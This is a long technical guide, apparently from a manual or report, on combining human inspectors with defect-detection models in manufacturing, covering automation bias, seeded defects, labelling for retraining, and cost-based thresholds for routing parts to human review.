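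To measure reliance, a plant needs parts whose condition it knows. It then counts how often inspectors overrule right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, separately for flags and for silence. If people search the example line's unflagged parts as well as they did before the model arrived, the daily counts are:

| | Right advice that inspectors overrule | Wrong advice that inspectors accept |
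|---|---|---|
| The model flags the part | 9.5 of 95 true flags | 49.5 of 495 false flags |
| The model leaves it unflagged | 188 of 9,405 good parts | 1 of 5 defective parts |

A single compliance rate would not show this. These inspectors judge nine flags in ten correctly, but they confirm only 135 of 590, or 23 percent, which looks like deep distrust. Someone who confirmed 23 percent of flags at random would have the same compliance rate but catch only about 22 defective parts.

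The defects in the lower right cell may simply be hard to see, so the cell alone does not show automation bias. To test for it, the plant can have one group of inspectors judge parts with defects the model missed, without seeing the model's findings, and a second group judge the same parts with the findings. If inspectors miss 20 percent of the defects without the findings and 40 percent with them, the 20-point difference is the effect of showing inspectors findings that omit the defect. With 100 judgements in each group, each on a different part, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. Splitting the results by defect type takes several times as many judgements.

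Questionnaires are easier to run but can miss differences in behaviour. Huegli and colleagues gave three groups of screeners a 12-item trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 7. The groups averaged 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0, differences easily explained by chance. Yet the group whose false alarms always fell on bags with a weapon was less likely to comply with false alarms than the other two. Part of that gap may come from how compliance was counted, since a screener who found the knife marked the knife and not the alarm.

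A questionnaire can still help explain a result. If inspectors dismiss many correct flags for dents, asking them why may reveal that the highlights are hard to see.

### Seeded defects with feedback

Seeding defects to measure misses works best with few seeds, so that inspectors behave as they normally would, whereas seeding to remedy inattention is meant to change their behaviour.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for the letters T and O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in one in ten ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed 50 extra displays, all containing a target, into 150 ordinary ones. In the fourth experiment, with 81 students, detection of targets in the ordinary displays rose from 68.7 to 74.4 percent, and false alarms did not increase.

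The benefit depended on which target the researchers seeded. In the second experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking in the third experiment may explain this, as students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often and did not look at more shapes overall. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* similarly found that, with several types of target, people detected each type better the more often it appeared. Seeding only scratches is therefore unlikely to help inspectors find more dents. When inspectors work after a model, the most useful defects to seed are the types the model tends to miss.

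Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards accepting everything was larger in studies that told people after every item whether they were right. When defects are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that a good item was good. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on seeded displays, and they recommend it, particularly after a miss. Their students who got feedback found 75.1 percent of targets, compared with 68.0 percent for those who did not, but these averages include the blocks without seeds or feedback, so the groups may simply have differed in skill.

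The number of seeds also matters. A quarter of the displays in the fourth experiment were seeds, a much higher share than any factory would use. Airports use inserted threats and covert tests to raise the share of bags with a threat to between 2 and 4 percent, according to Huegli and colleagues. On the example line, adding 100 seeded defects to the unflagged parts would raise their defect rate from one in 1,882 to about one in 91. Inspectors would see two or three defects in every 20-minute session, and inspecting the seeds would take about eight minutes a day in total.

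Inspectors who find 100 unflagged defects a day might conclude that the model misses half of all defects. The screen should show them after each verdict which defects were seeded, as threat image projection does. Someone should also recheck each seeded part or image, as the airport in Buser and colleagues' trial did with its bags, because an inspector who finds the seeded defect may overlook a real one.

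The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and the performance data are secret. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that the inserted images give screeners frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. In breast screening, by contrast, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

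Seeding may also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their students searched for letters, which are so easy to identify that there were hardly any false alarms to begin with. Scratches near the limit of acceptability are harder to judge, so a plant should count false rejects before and after it starts seeding.

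### Unflagged parts in the review queue

Mixing unflagged parts into the queue without identifying them can also keep reviewers from judging every part by its flag. This works only if the screen hides the highlights until the reviewer has given a first verdict.

Adding 590 randomly chosen unflagged parts would double the example line's queue to 1,180 parts and the review time to 98 minutes. On average, only 0.3 of the added parts would be defective, so reviewers would catch almost no additional defects. The share of defective parts in the queue would fall from 16 to 8 percent, and research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would then require stronger evidence before rejecting a part.

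To catch more defects, the plant would do better to add the parts that score just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1.64 to 1.24 adds 578 parts, three of them defective, which is about ten times as many defects as in a random sample of that size. A few seeded defects without flags would do more to keep reviewers searching than hundreds of good parts.

### Time limits and rotation

Recommended limits on continuous inspection vary widely. See and colleagues recommend at most two hours, while European screeners stop after 20 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest considering 30 to 40 minutes, and the working screeners who answered their survey found it hard to continue after 39 minutes on average. *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2019) reports no difference in performance between people who took breaks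 during an hour-long simulation and people who did not.

These results don't justify fixed 40-minute sessions in a noisy factory. The screeners in the field trial worked in a quiet room and could stop whenever they felt tired. Detection got worse when the pace was high, so inspectors may miss more defects if parts pile up and they are expected to catch up than if their sessions run ten minutes too long.

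In the field trial, differences between people explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, pace, time of day and the passing months combined. But it is hard to select good inspectors in advance. See and colleagues describe research with more than 1,000 US airport screeners in which no test or group of tests explained more than 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. A plant can instead use each inspector's results on seeded defects to decide who needs training, a slower pace or shorter sessions.

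### Telling inspectors where the model is weak

Inspectors can't match their reliance on a model to its accuracy if nobody tells them how accurate it is. Huegli and colleagues told their screeners the detector's overall detection and false alarm rates, then gave them 66 practice images with feedback. The researchers did not say how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a bag that contained a weapon, and misplaced alarms still led screeners to miss knives. Because all groups received the same kind of briefing, the experiment can't show how much it helped.

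For the example line, a useful notice would be short and specific: "The model misses one dent in five and almost no scratches. Five flags in six are false, mostly reflections near the rim." The plant can test the notice by giving it to half of its inspectors and comparing the two halves on the same known parts. If the notice works, inspectors who have it will find more unflagged dents without dismissing more true flags. The plant has to revise the notice whenever the model or its threshold changes. Otherwise, if an update makes the model miss scratches instead of dents, inspectors will keep searching for dents.

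## Using inspectors' marks to train the model

The verdicts inspectors give on a review screen can help train the model's next version. On the example line, reviewing the flags produces 590 *marks* a day, each one an inspector's recorded judgement on a part or area. Someone then has to settle conflicting marks, retrain the model, test it and approve its release.

Inspectors' raw verdicts make poor training data when defects are rare. Before the line had a model, its inspectors rejected 80 defective parts and 198 good ones a day. A model trained on one day of those verdicts would get 278 parts labeled defective, 71 percent of them actually good, and 20 defective parts labeled good.

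### What a mark should record

The simplest mark is "accept" or "reject". Blondheim objects that this discards the size of the defect, so pores just under and just over the limit get opposite labels. Limits can also differ between areas of the same casting, with sealing surfaces often stricter than surfaces that have no function. A more useful mark has five fields:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
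| Verdict | Reject | Gives the outcome under today's limits |
| Location | Outline on the sealing face | Teaches the model where the defect is and shows which limit applies |
| Type | Pore | Allows separate error rates for each kind of defect |
| Severity | 2.1 mm | Lets an engineer recalculate the verdict if the limit changes |
| Confidence | Unsure | Sends the part to a second inspector |

If a customer tightens the pore-size limit from 2.0 to 1.5 mm, an engineer can relabel old marks without reinspecting the parts, provided inspectors also measured the pores they accepted.

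The confidence field can help inspectors mark defects they would otherwise leave out. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), people looking for solar panels in remotely sensed images rarely marked anything else by mistake, but they missed panels more often. They were highly confident about 84 percent of the objects they marked. The paper suggests asking people to mark doubtful objects too and having others recheck them.

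Software should log the model's version, its score and whether the inspector saw the model's flag before judging. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) also propose a timeline of cases when people overrode the model, but they have not yet tested their design. For inspectors who work with the part itself instead of a screen, *Physical Annotation for Automated Optical Inspection* (2025) proposes a pointer that records where on it they point out a defect.

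### When inspectors disagree

Suppose the limit for pores is 2.0 mm, but the morning shift rejects anything above 1.8 mm and the afternoon shift anything above 2.2 mm. Pores between those sizes then get both labels, so the model can't learn where the limit is. More marks from the same two shifts won't help. The plant has to measure the pores or agree on a standard.

Occasional slips are easier to fix, because a second inspector will usually judge the part correctly. On the example line, inspectors wrongly judge 10 percent of the 590 parts flagged each day, which puts 59 wrong labels into the training data. If a second inspector marks the same parts independently, the two will disagree on about 106. A third inspector can settle those, leaving about 17 wrong labels. The extra work takes just under an hour a day. The gain is smaller if inspectors tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

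The third inspector should judge the part before seeing the earlier verdicts. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers can also cling to an initial judgement, and that they find reviewing almost as tedious as marking. It suggests an "in-between" label for difficult cases, so the team can work on them separately.

The plant can also keep the disagreement as a *soft label*. If eight of eleven inspectors call a part defective, the model trains towards a score of 0.73 instead of 1. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues collected at least eleven judgements on each object in four public image collections, and eleven more on ambiguous ones. Collecting eleven judgements on every flagged part would take nine hours a day on the example line, so soft labels make more sense for a small set of borderline parts.

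### Choosing the parts worth labelling

Most new images look like thousands the model has already trained on. In *active learning*, software picks out the images whose labels are likely to improve the model most. Inspectors label them, an engineer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. A simple rule is to pick images with middling scores, such as those between 0.2 and 0.8.

*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes early industrial work on images of shavers and toothbrush parts from Philips and car air vents from Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese manufacturer. Active learning reduced the labelling needed, but the size of the reduction depended on the product, the available images and the selection method, and the paper gives no figure. People also labelled less accurately over time, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

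In *FuDU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 1,000 labelled images of nuclear fuel rods. They gave it 2,000 new images, 295 of which showed defects, in four batches. After each batch, they added labels for the selected images, retrained the detector and tested it on a separate set of 1,000 images. The score below, mean average precision, reaches 100 when a detector finds and correctly names every defect without false alarms.

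| How the software chose images | Images labelled, of 2,000 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 320 | 85.3 |
| Middling confidence | about 270 | 88.7 |
| FuDU | about 308 | 96.0 |
| All images | 2,000 | 96.4 |

FuDU used about 1,310 labels, including those for the 1,000 images needed at the start, instead of 3,000, but lost 0.4 points.

Choosing by confidence did much worse because a detector that misses a defect often treats the area as normal instead of giving it a middling score, so this rule skips the image. In the experiment, it selected only about 187 of the 295 images with defects. FuDU also measures how far each image is from typical normal and defective images, and always selects an image if that distance is very large or if the detector is very unsure about a suspected defect. Prasad and Sharma (2026), in *Hard to See, Hard to Label*, likewise found that selecting by uncertainty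 alone often misses subtle, rare defects such as hairline cracks. They retrieved more of these defects by also considering how hard an image is to interpret and whether the selection covers every kind of defect.

Wang and colleagues' headline recall of 99.3 percent must be the share of defective images that the software selected for labelling, about 293 of 295, because labelling every image scores 100 percent on the same measure. It does not measure how many defects the finished detector catches.

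The saving in labelling also varies a lot. On images of solar cells, 40 percent of them defective, FuDU selected 45 percent of the images for labelling, and its final score was 0.8 points lower than with full labelling. On the fuel rods, reducing the number of typical images it used for comparison from 50 to 20 doubled the share of images that needed labels to 32 percent and lowered the final score to 93.2. A plant would have to tune the method on its own parts before counting on a saving.

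### Marks that lean towards the suggestion

Most marks on the example line come from inspectors who have already seen the model's flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people fail to correct AI suggestions when correcting them takes effort. That experiment, described in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), used tables of greenhouse gas emissions, not images.

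Participants each checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Some of the figures were deliberately wrong. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they called a figure wrong, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to enter a value accepted more wrong figures, as the safety report says. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, found no difference in accuracy.

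The experiment therefore shows that extra work makes people accept more suggestions, but not that it makes their marks less accurate overall. On a review screen, inspectors might dismiss too many flags if confirming one means filling in five fields while dismissing it takes one click. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections. On the example line, someone else could measure the 135 parts that inspectors confirm each day.

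People who viewed AI favourably also accepted more wrong figures, though the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10 percent made no difference. Participants caught 82 percent of the planted spelling or digit errors but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the rules. Inspectors may similarly notice a wrong flag on an obviously intact area but confirm one on a scratch just within the limit.

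Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would have marked the tables without them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotes from community discussions by theme, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. The majority's labels overlapped with the model's by 40 percent when people saw no suggestions and by 81 to 87 percent when they did. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the same model output scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions in text form.

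Choosing a theme is more subjective than finding a crack, and the effect is smaller in image labelling. In *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023), people chose the proposed label for small everyday photographs 78.6 percent of the time when they saw the proposal and 73.8 percent when they did not. Penquitt and colleagues found a clear bias toward the proposed label in some image collections and little or none in a collection of street scenes. Some suggestions also help people label correctly. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), 54 people labelled more accurately with a model's assistance. But the mistakes left in the data are more likely to match the model's own, so retraining reinforces them.

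To measure how much inspectors lean toward agreeing with the flags, the example line could hide the flags on a random tenth of its flagged parts and mix those parts with an equal number of unflagged ones. Inspecting these 118 parts takes about ten minutes a day. After 20 days, the plant can compare the share of flagged parts that inspectors reject when the flag is visible and when it is hidden, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. A difference could also mean that the flags helped inspectors find real defects, so an expert has to check a sample of marks from both groups.

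### Defects that nobody marks

In review-only inspection, inspectors never mark the five defective parts that the model doesn't flag each day. Suppose that inspectors judge every flag correctly and the plant retrains the model twice on their marks. The new versions learn to ignore harmless reflections, so they raise fewer false alarms. The plant measures each version's accuracy on the 590 parts that the first version flagged, and the later versions flag only parts from that group.

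| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts flagged, of 100 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| Good parts flagged, of 9,900 | 495 | 250 | 100 |
| Measured accuracy on the 590 marked parts | 16% | 58% | 83% |
| Defective parts that escape | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Measured accuracy rises fivefold, while the number of escapes first stays the same and then increases. The plant could notice the third version's three new misses by counting defects separately, because inspectors marked those parts. But the original five misses don't appear in any of the plant's figures.

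The problem gets worse if the plant uses every unflagged part as an example of a good one. Over a year of 250 working days, about 1,250 defective parts would enter the training data labeled as good. A detector that compares image patches with stored patches from good parts might then store patches that show defects and treat similar defects as normal.

Large image collections have a similar gap. *ECCV Caption* (2022), a paper on matching images to captions, describes how labels become biased when people see only the candidates a model has selected. Penquitt and colleagues found that most label errors in their four collections were missing objects rather than wrong names. In COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, the missing objects they found equalled 44 percent of the original number of labels. The figure fell to 7 percent when they left out small or doubtful objects, but small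 defects can matter a great deal in inspection. Even their new labels, made after three passes over each image, omitted about 6 percent of the visible objects in COCO.

### Finding the missing defects

The example line can get unflagged defects into its training data in several ways. The figures below are based on the assumption that inspectors take five seconds per part and find 80 percent of the defects in the parts they inspect.

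| Source | Time per day | Unflagged defects found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Searching all 9,410 unflagged parts | 13 hours | 4 |
| Searching a random 5 percent of them | 39 minutes | 0.2 |
| Searching the 578 parts just below the threshold | 48 minutes | 2.4 |
| Customer returns, if customers report one defect in ten | Tracing each return to its image | 0.5 |

A random sample yields about one defect a week, and inspectors will wrongly reject about 47 good parts in that time. Someone has to confirm every reject, or most of the new defect labels will be on good parts. Random sampling is still worthwhile because it can reveal defects that the model confidently scores as normal, and the plant needs it to audit the parts the model clears.

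Parts just below the threshold are a much better source of training examples, but they contain only three of the five unflagged defects because the other two score too low. Some low-scoring defects may be in images unlike anything in the training data, which FuDU's distance measure is meant to pick out. That measure will also miss a defect that looks entirely normal to the model.

Customer returns can include those defects, since customers find them regardless of the model's score. Returns arrive weeks or months later, so the plant has to put a serial number on each part and keep the images until then. Ninety days of production at one image per part comes to 900,000 images, or about 1.8 terabytes at 2 megabytes each. An inspector should also check that the defect is visible in the stored image. If a pore was still under the surface when the camera photographed the casting, labelling that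 image "defective" trains the model to reject a surface that looks good.

### Testing and approving a new version

A plant can compare versions of the model fairly only on a fixed test set that it never uses for training. The set should include defects from random searches and customer returns as well as from flags, and experts should label it without seeing the model's findings. All images of the same part must be in either the training set or the test set, not both. Otherwise, the model may do well by recognising a part from its training data.

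Suppose the test set has 300 defective parts and the current version flags 285. The new version flags eight of the 15 that the current one missed but misses two that the current one caught, for a total of 291. The miss rate appears to fall from 5 to 3 percent. If the two versions were equally good, however, the ten parts on which they disagree would still split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11 percent of the time. Picking the best of ten retrained versions on this test set would make a lucky result more likely, so the plant should keep a second test set for the final check.

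The new version also needs its own threshold. Rožanec and colleagues note that scores are distributed differently from one model to another, so the old threshold may produce far more or far fewer flags. The plant can compare the two versions fairly by setting both to flag the same number of good parts and counting the defects each catches. It should count each type of defect separately, since a new version that finds three more scratches but misses three more dents has the same total as the old one.

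Oppermann and colleagues describe how reviewers' corrections can improve a model, but not who should approve the retrained model. The quality engineer responsible for escapes is a sensible choice, because the people who trained it may be keen to release it. The engineer's approval should record which marks went into training, the results for each type of defect and the new threshold. The plant should keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

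Frequent retraining makes it harder to base this approval on evidence. Searching just below the threshold for a five-day week adds only about 12 defects that the model missed, so a model retrained every week would rarely improve enough for a test on 300 defective parts to confirm the improvement.

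## Deciding which parts the model may judge alone

A plant with a tested model can let it judge the clearest cases alone. The model accepts parts with defect scores below one threshold, rejects those above a higher threshold, and leaves the rest to human inspectors. Engineers call this *routing*. The right thresholds depend on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Two thresholds from three costs

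Suppose an escape costs the example line 500 euros, a false reject 20 euros and a review 1 euro. Suppose also that reviewers make no mistakes and that the model's score is calibrated, so that it equals the probability *p* that the part is defective. The expected costs are then:

| Treatment | Expected cost in euros |
|---|---|
| Accept unseen | 500*p* |
| Reject unseen | 20(1 − *p*) |
| Send to a reviewer | 1 |

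Accepting a part is cheaper than reviewing it when 500*p* < 1, which means *p* < 0.002. Rejecting a part is cheaper than reviewing it when 20(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* > 0.95.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) traces the idea of passing uncertain cases to a person back to Chow's reject rule. In the rule's simplest form, every error costs the same and one threshold on the classifier's confidence is enough. Unequal costs lead to two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves that the two-threshold rule has the lowest expected cost if the scores are calibrated and the reviewers never err. The proof also covers the case where reviews cost too much to be worthwhile. On the example line that happens at about 19 euros a review, and the best policy is then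 a single threshold at 20/520, or about 0.038.

Five seconds of an inspector's time costs only a few cents, so most of the assumed one-euro review cost must come from taking the part off the line and putting it back. If reviewers worked from stored images at 5 cents a review, the lower threshold would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the plant would need a model whose scores are accurate at that level.

A plant that can't estimate the cost of an escape can instead set a limit on escapes and look for the pair of thresholds that meets it with the fewest reviews. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) takes this kind of approach, testing a range of thresholds to see how the best pair changes with the performance target and the distribution of scores.

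### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

If reviewers miss 10 percent of the defective parts they see, a review costs 1 + 50*p* euros on average. The lower threshold rises only slightly, from 1/500 to 1/450. The upper threshold drops from 0.95 to 19/70, or about 0.27, because it makes little sense to send a probably defective part to a reviewer who may pass it when rejecting it costs at most 20 euros.

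Reviewers also reject some good parts. With both kinds of mistake, the thresholds are

*p*(low) = (*V* + *fR*) / [(1 − *m*)*E* + *fR*]

*p*(high) = [(1 − *f*)*R* − *V*] / [(1 − *f*)*R* + *mE*]

where *E*, *R* and *V* are the costs of an escape, a false reject and a review, *m* is the share of defective parts that reviewers miss, and *f* is the share of good parts that they reject. If *m* and *f* are both 10 percent, the thresholds are 0.0066 and 0.25.

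The next table applies these thresholds to the example model, which can flag 95 of the 100 defective parts while raising 495 false alarms. The table assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated.

| Reviewers | Thresholds | Accepted unseen | Reviewed | Rejected unseen | Escapes | Good parts rejected | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.002 and 0.95 | 8,670 | 1,304 | 26 | 1.6 | 0.4 | €2,100 |
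| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.002 and 0.95 | 8,670 | 1,304 | 26 | 8.9 | 124 | €8,200 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.0066 and 0.25 | 9,267 | 628 | 105 | 6.3 | 94 | €5,600 |

Adjusting the thresholds to the reviewers' real error rates halves the number of reviews and saves about 2,600 euros a day. If the model judged every part at the best single threshold, mistakes would cost about 9,400 euros a day.

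The formula may send more parts to review than the plant's reviewers can handle. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) recommends resetting thresholds on separate production lots, taking into account reinspection capacity, the acceptable level of remaining defects and the share of good product kept. The plant can account for capacity by raising the review cost in the formula until the queue is short enough. If reviewers made no mistakes, treating each review as if it cost 4.20 euros would reduce the example line's queue to about 600 reviews a day.

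### Turning scores into probabilities

All of this arithmetic fails if a score of 0.002 doesn't mean a 1 in 500 chance of a defect. Scores are often wrong because the data used to train or calibrate the model contained far more defects than the line does. The correction for this is

odds on the line = odds from the model × (defect odds on the line / defect odds in the data)

If half the images in the data showed defects and 1 percent of the line's parts are defective, the last factor is 1/99. A part the model scores at 0.5 then has only a 1 in 100 chance of being defective. Without the correction, the example line would send almost 5,900 parts a day to perfect reviewers, instead of 1,304, and would reject about 55 good parts without human review.

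Scores that are too low do more harm. If they understate the odds of a defect fivefold, the line accepts parts with up to a 1 in 100 chance of being defective, and the number of defective parts that go undetected rises from 1.6 to 5 a day.

To test calibration, an engineer groups parts by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that turned out to be defective. The *expected calibration error* is the average of the differences between the two, usually over ten equal score ranges. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a defective part as 1 and a good one as 0. Lower values are better for both measures.

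Calibration error and the Brier score are of little use for judging an accept threshold of 0.002. About 98 percent of the example line's parts would have scores in the first of the ten ranges, from 0 to 0.1. A useless model that gave every part a score of 0.01 would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent.

The usual repair is *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to parts whose condition is known:

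*p* = 1 / (1 + exp{−[*a* + *b* ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))]})

Here *s* is the raw score, and *a* and *b* come from the data. *Isotonic regression* instead fits a step function that never decreases. It assumes less about the shape of the curve but can overfit a small sample.

Megahed and Chen applied Platt scaling to three models on five manufacturing tasks, and the Brier score improved in 13 of the 15 combinations. On the metal pans, though, calibration left CLIP with a poorly set threshold and cut its accuracy from 91.0 to 64.1 percent. For that task, they used the same images, only ten of each class, to set up the model and to calibrate it.

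The other tasks had separate calibration sets of 17 to 25 images per class. That might be enough to place a threshold in the middle of the range, but not to decide which parts to accept without human inspection. On the example line, a true defect probability of 0.002 corresponds to a score of about 0.17 from a model calibrated on equal numbers of good and defective parts. Fewer than 2 percent of defective parts score that low, so a set of 25 would most likely contain none. The calibration curve would then extrapolate from defects that are easier to see.

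The plant can check this region directly. About 716 of the example line's parts score between 0.001 and 0.003 each day, so collecting 5,000 takes a week. Inspecting them takes about seven hours, and around nine should be defective. If inspectors find exactly nine, the 95 percent range for the true rate is 0.8 to 3.4 per thousand, which would rule out a fivefold error but not a smaller one. Inspectors also miss some of these defects, which makes the model look safer than it is, so the plant has to divide the count by their detection rate or use a more reliable inspection method for the check.

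### Reading a curve of error against coverage

Researchers often summarise routing with a curve. The horizontal axis shows *coverage*, the share of parts that the model judges alone, and the vertical axis shows the error rate among those parts. Such a curve is easy to misread because it shows an average, while the cost rule depends on the riskiest parts that the line accepts. The two differ widely on the example line:

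| Accept parts scoring below | Share of parts accepted unseen | Defective parts among them | Average defect rate | Defect rate just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 86.7% | 1.6 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.0066 | 92.7% | 3.8 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 150 |
| 0.038 | 97.2% | 11 | 1 in 880 | 1 in 26 |
| 0.12 | 98.5% | 20 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 8 |

An engineer who applied the 1-in-500 limit to the curve would choose the last row and let 20 defective parts escape a day. The curve's slope matters more than its height, because raising coverage from 97.2 to 98.5 percent saves about 130 reviews, worth 130 euros, but adds nine escapes that cost 4,500 euros.

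The curve should also show missed defects separately, because when defects are rare, a model can miss most of them and still have a low overall error rate. If half the parts in the test set are defective, the curve needs reweighting to match the production line's defect rate.

Stricter thresholds don't always lower the error rate either. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes that the error rate is guaranteed to fall steadily as the threshold changes only if confidence and loss are related in the right way. If a model gives one type of dent very low defect scores, parts with those dents will be among the last that a stricter accept threshold sends to a reviewer.

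*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) reports results at several confidence levels for a network that classifies six kinds of steel surface defects. The network passed an image to a person if its confidence was below 0.90 or if its top two answers were less than 0.10 apart. Of 270 test images, it judged 33 (12 percent) alone and got them all right. With only 33 images, the true error rate could be as high as 10.6 percent.

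Both of the network's mistakes had a confidence below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have let it judge 256 images, or 95 percent, without an error. That looks far better, but the threshold was chosen using the test results and would need to be confirmed on new images. The 223 images with a confidence between 0.60 and 0.90 were all correct, though their average confidence was only 0.80, which suggests that calibration could cut the review queue considerably.

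Even with no errors in 256 images, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.4 percent, seven times the example line's limit of 1 in 500. The test also contained no defect-free images, so it measured how often the model confused types of defect, but not how often it raised false alarms or passed defective parts as good. Accuracy fell from 99.3 to 87.8 percent under mild blur, noise and brightness changes, and to 38.5 percent under stronger ones, so a threshold chosen on clean images may be unsafe when the camera is dirty.

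### Starting from an error rate instead of costs

*Conformal prediction* sets thresholds without calibrated scores. The plant runs the model on known defective parts that it has not trained on. To accept at most 2 percent of defective parts without human inspection, the plant sets the lower threshold so that about 98 percent of these parts score above it. It sets the upper threshold in the same way, using known good parts.

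The full method gives each new part a set of plausible labels, which can contain "good", "defective", both or neither. If the set contains exactly one label, the line acts on it. Otherwise, the part goes to a person. With two labels and scores based on probability, this always amounts to two-threshold routing.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on which parts it averages over. An overall guarantee that 99 percent of parts will have the right label in their set is useless on the example line, because calling every part good would meet it. Singh and colleagues tested this problem on 15 tabular datasets with one rarer class, including one on failures in Scania trucks. With an overall guarantee, coverage of the rare class fell below 1 percent in the worst cases. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the rare class's coverage by an average of 61.7 percentage points. They did not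 test images, but the arithmetic behind the failure is the same for rare defects.

Separate guarantees require at least 49 defective parts in the calibration set for a limit of 2 percent, and at least 999 for a limit of 0.1 percent. With fewer, the method can't rule out a defect in any part, so the line accepts no parts without human inspection. The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With a 2 percent limit and exactly 49 defective parts, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the true share of defective parts accepted without human inspection exceeds 5.9 percent.

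The method assumes that future parts come from the same mix as the calibration parts. A new kind of defect breaks that assumption. Singh and colleagues treat an empty label set as a sign of an unfamiliar case, but with two labels and probability-based scores, an empty set occurs only when the score is in the middle range. An unfamiliar part with a very low score would still get the single label "good".

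### Different reviewers and different defects

*Learning to defer* accounts for where people make mistakes. Engineers use examples of the reviewers' verdicts to train the model together with a second component that selects which parts to pass on. The system then sends a part to a person only when the person is likely to do better than the model.

Applying a simplified version to the example line shows the benefit. Suppose reviewers miss 5 percent of scratches and 60 percent of dents, and reject no good parts. With the costs used above, the upper threshold is 0.42 for a suspected scratch but only 0.06 for a suspected dent. The line would scrap a part with a 10 percent chance of a dent because a reviewer would probably miss a dent if there were one.

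The approach requires reviewers' verdicts on many parts whose true condition is known. It also assumes that reviewers will keep making the same mistakes, but those mistakes may change with training, new staff or better lighting.

Thresholds can also vary with the cost of the defect. With perfect reviewers, the threshold is 0.0005 for a pore on a sealing face that costs 2,000 euros if it escapes, and 0.02 for a cosmetic scratch that costs 50 euros. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* likewise concludes that no single confidence threshold suits financial document entries with different consequences.

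If one part can have several defects, the plant should add up their expected costs. A part with a 0.0004 chance of the pore and a 0.01 chance of the scratch is below both thresholds, but accepting it costs 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30 euros on average, which is more than a review costs. Using separate thresholds also leaves less data for setting each one. A test set of 300 defective parts with six equally common defects has only 50 examples of each.

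### Parts that fit no known category

A classifier trained on six kinds of defect has to divide its probability among those six, even for a kind of stain that was not in its training data. It may label the stain as one of the six with high confidence. With an *unknown* class, such parts go to a human inspector whatever their score.

Semiconductor makers face this problem when they sort wafers by the pattern their failed chips form. Chu and Chung (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, distinguish several reasons why a classification may be uncertain. One is that the wafer belongs to none of the known classes, which earlier research has treated as a separate problem. Another is that its pattern lies between two known ones, such as a cluster at the centre and a ring around it.

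Their own system handles the second case with three routes. It names one class when the pattern is clear, gives an engineer two to choose between when the top candidates are known to look alike, and otherwise asks for a full review. They report better defect recognition and more meaningful class pairs than conventional methods on WM-811K, a public collection of wafer maps. The cost savings they describe come from illustrative scenarios. The two-class route would be most useful in a factory where the two candidates need different repairs, since the reviewer has only one distinction left to make.

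Detecting an unknown class requires a measure of unfamiliarity that does not depend on the defect score, such as the distance from the nearest training images. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) combines an anomaly detector with a classifier to inspect the print on electric shavers. The detector looks for defects first, then the classifier labels each one and estimates how uncertain the label is, so people can concentrate on the uncertain cases.

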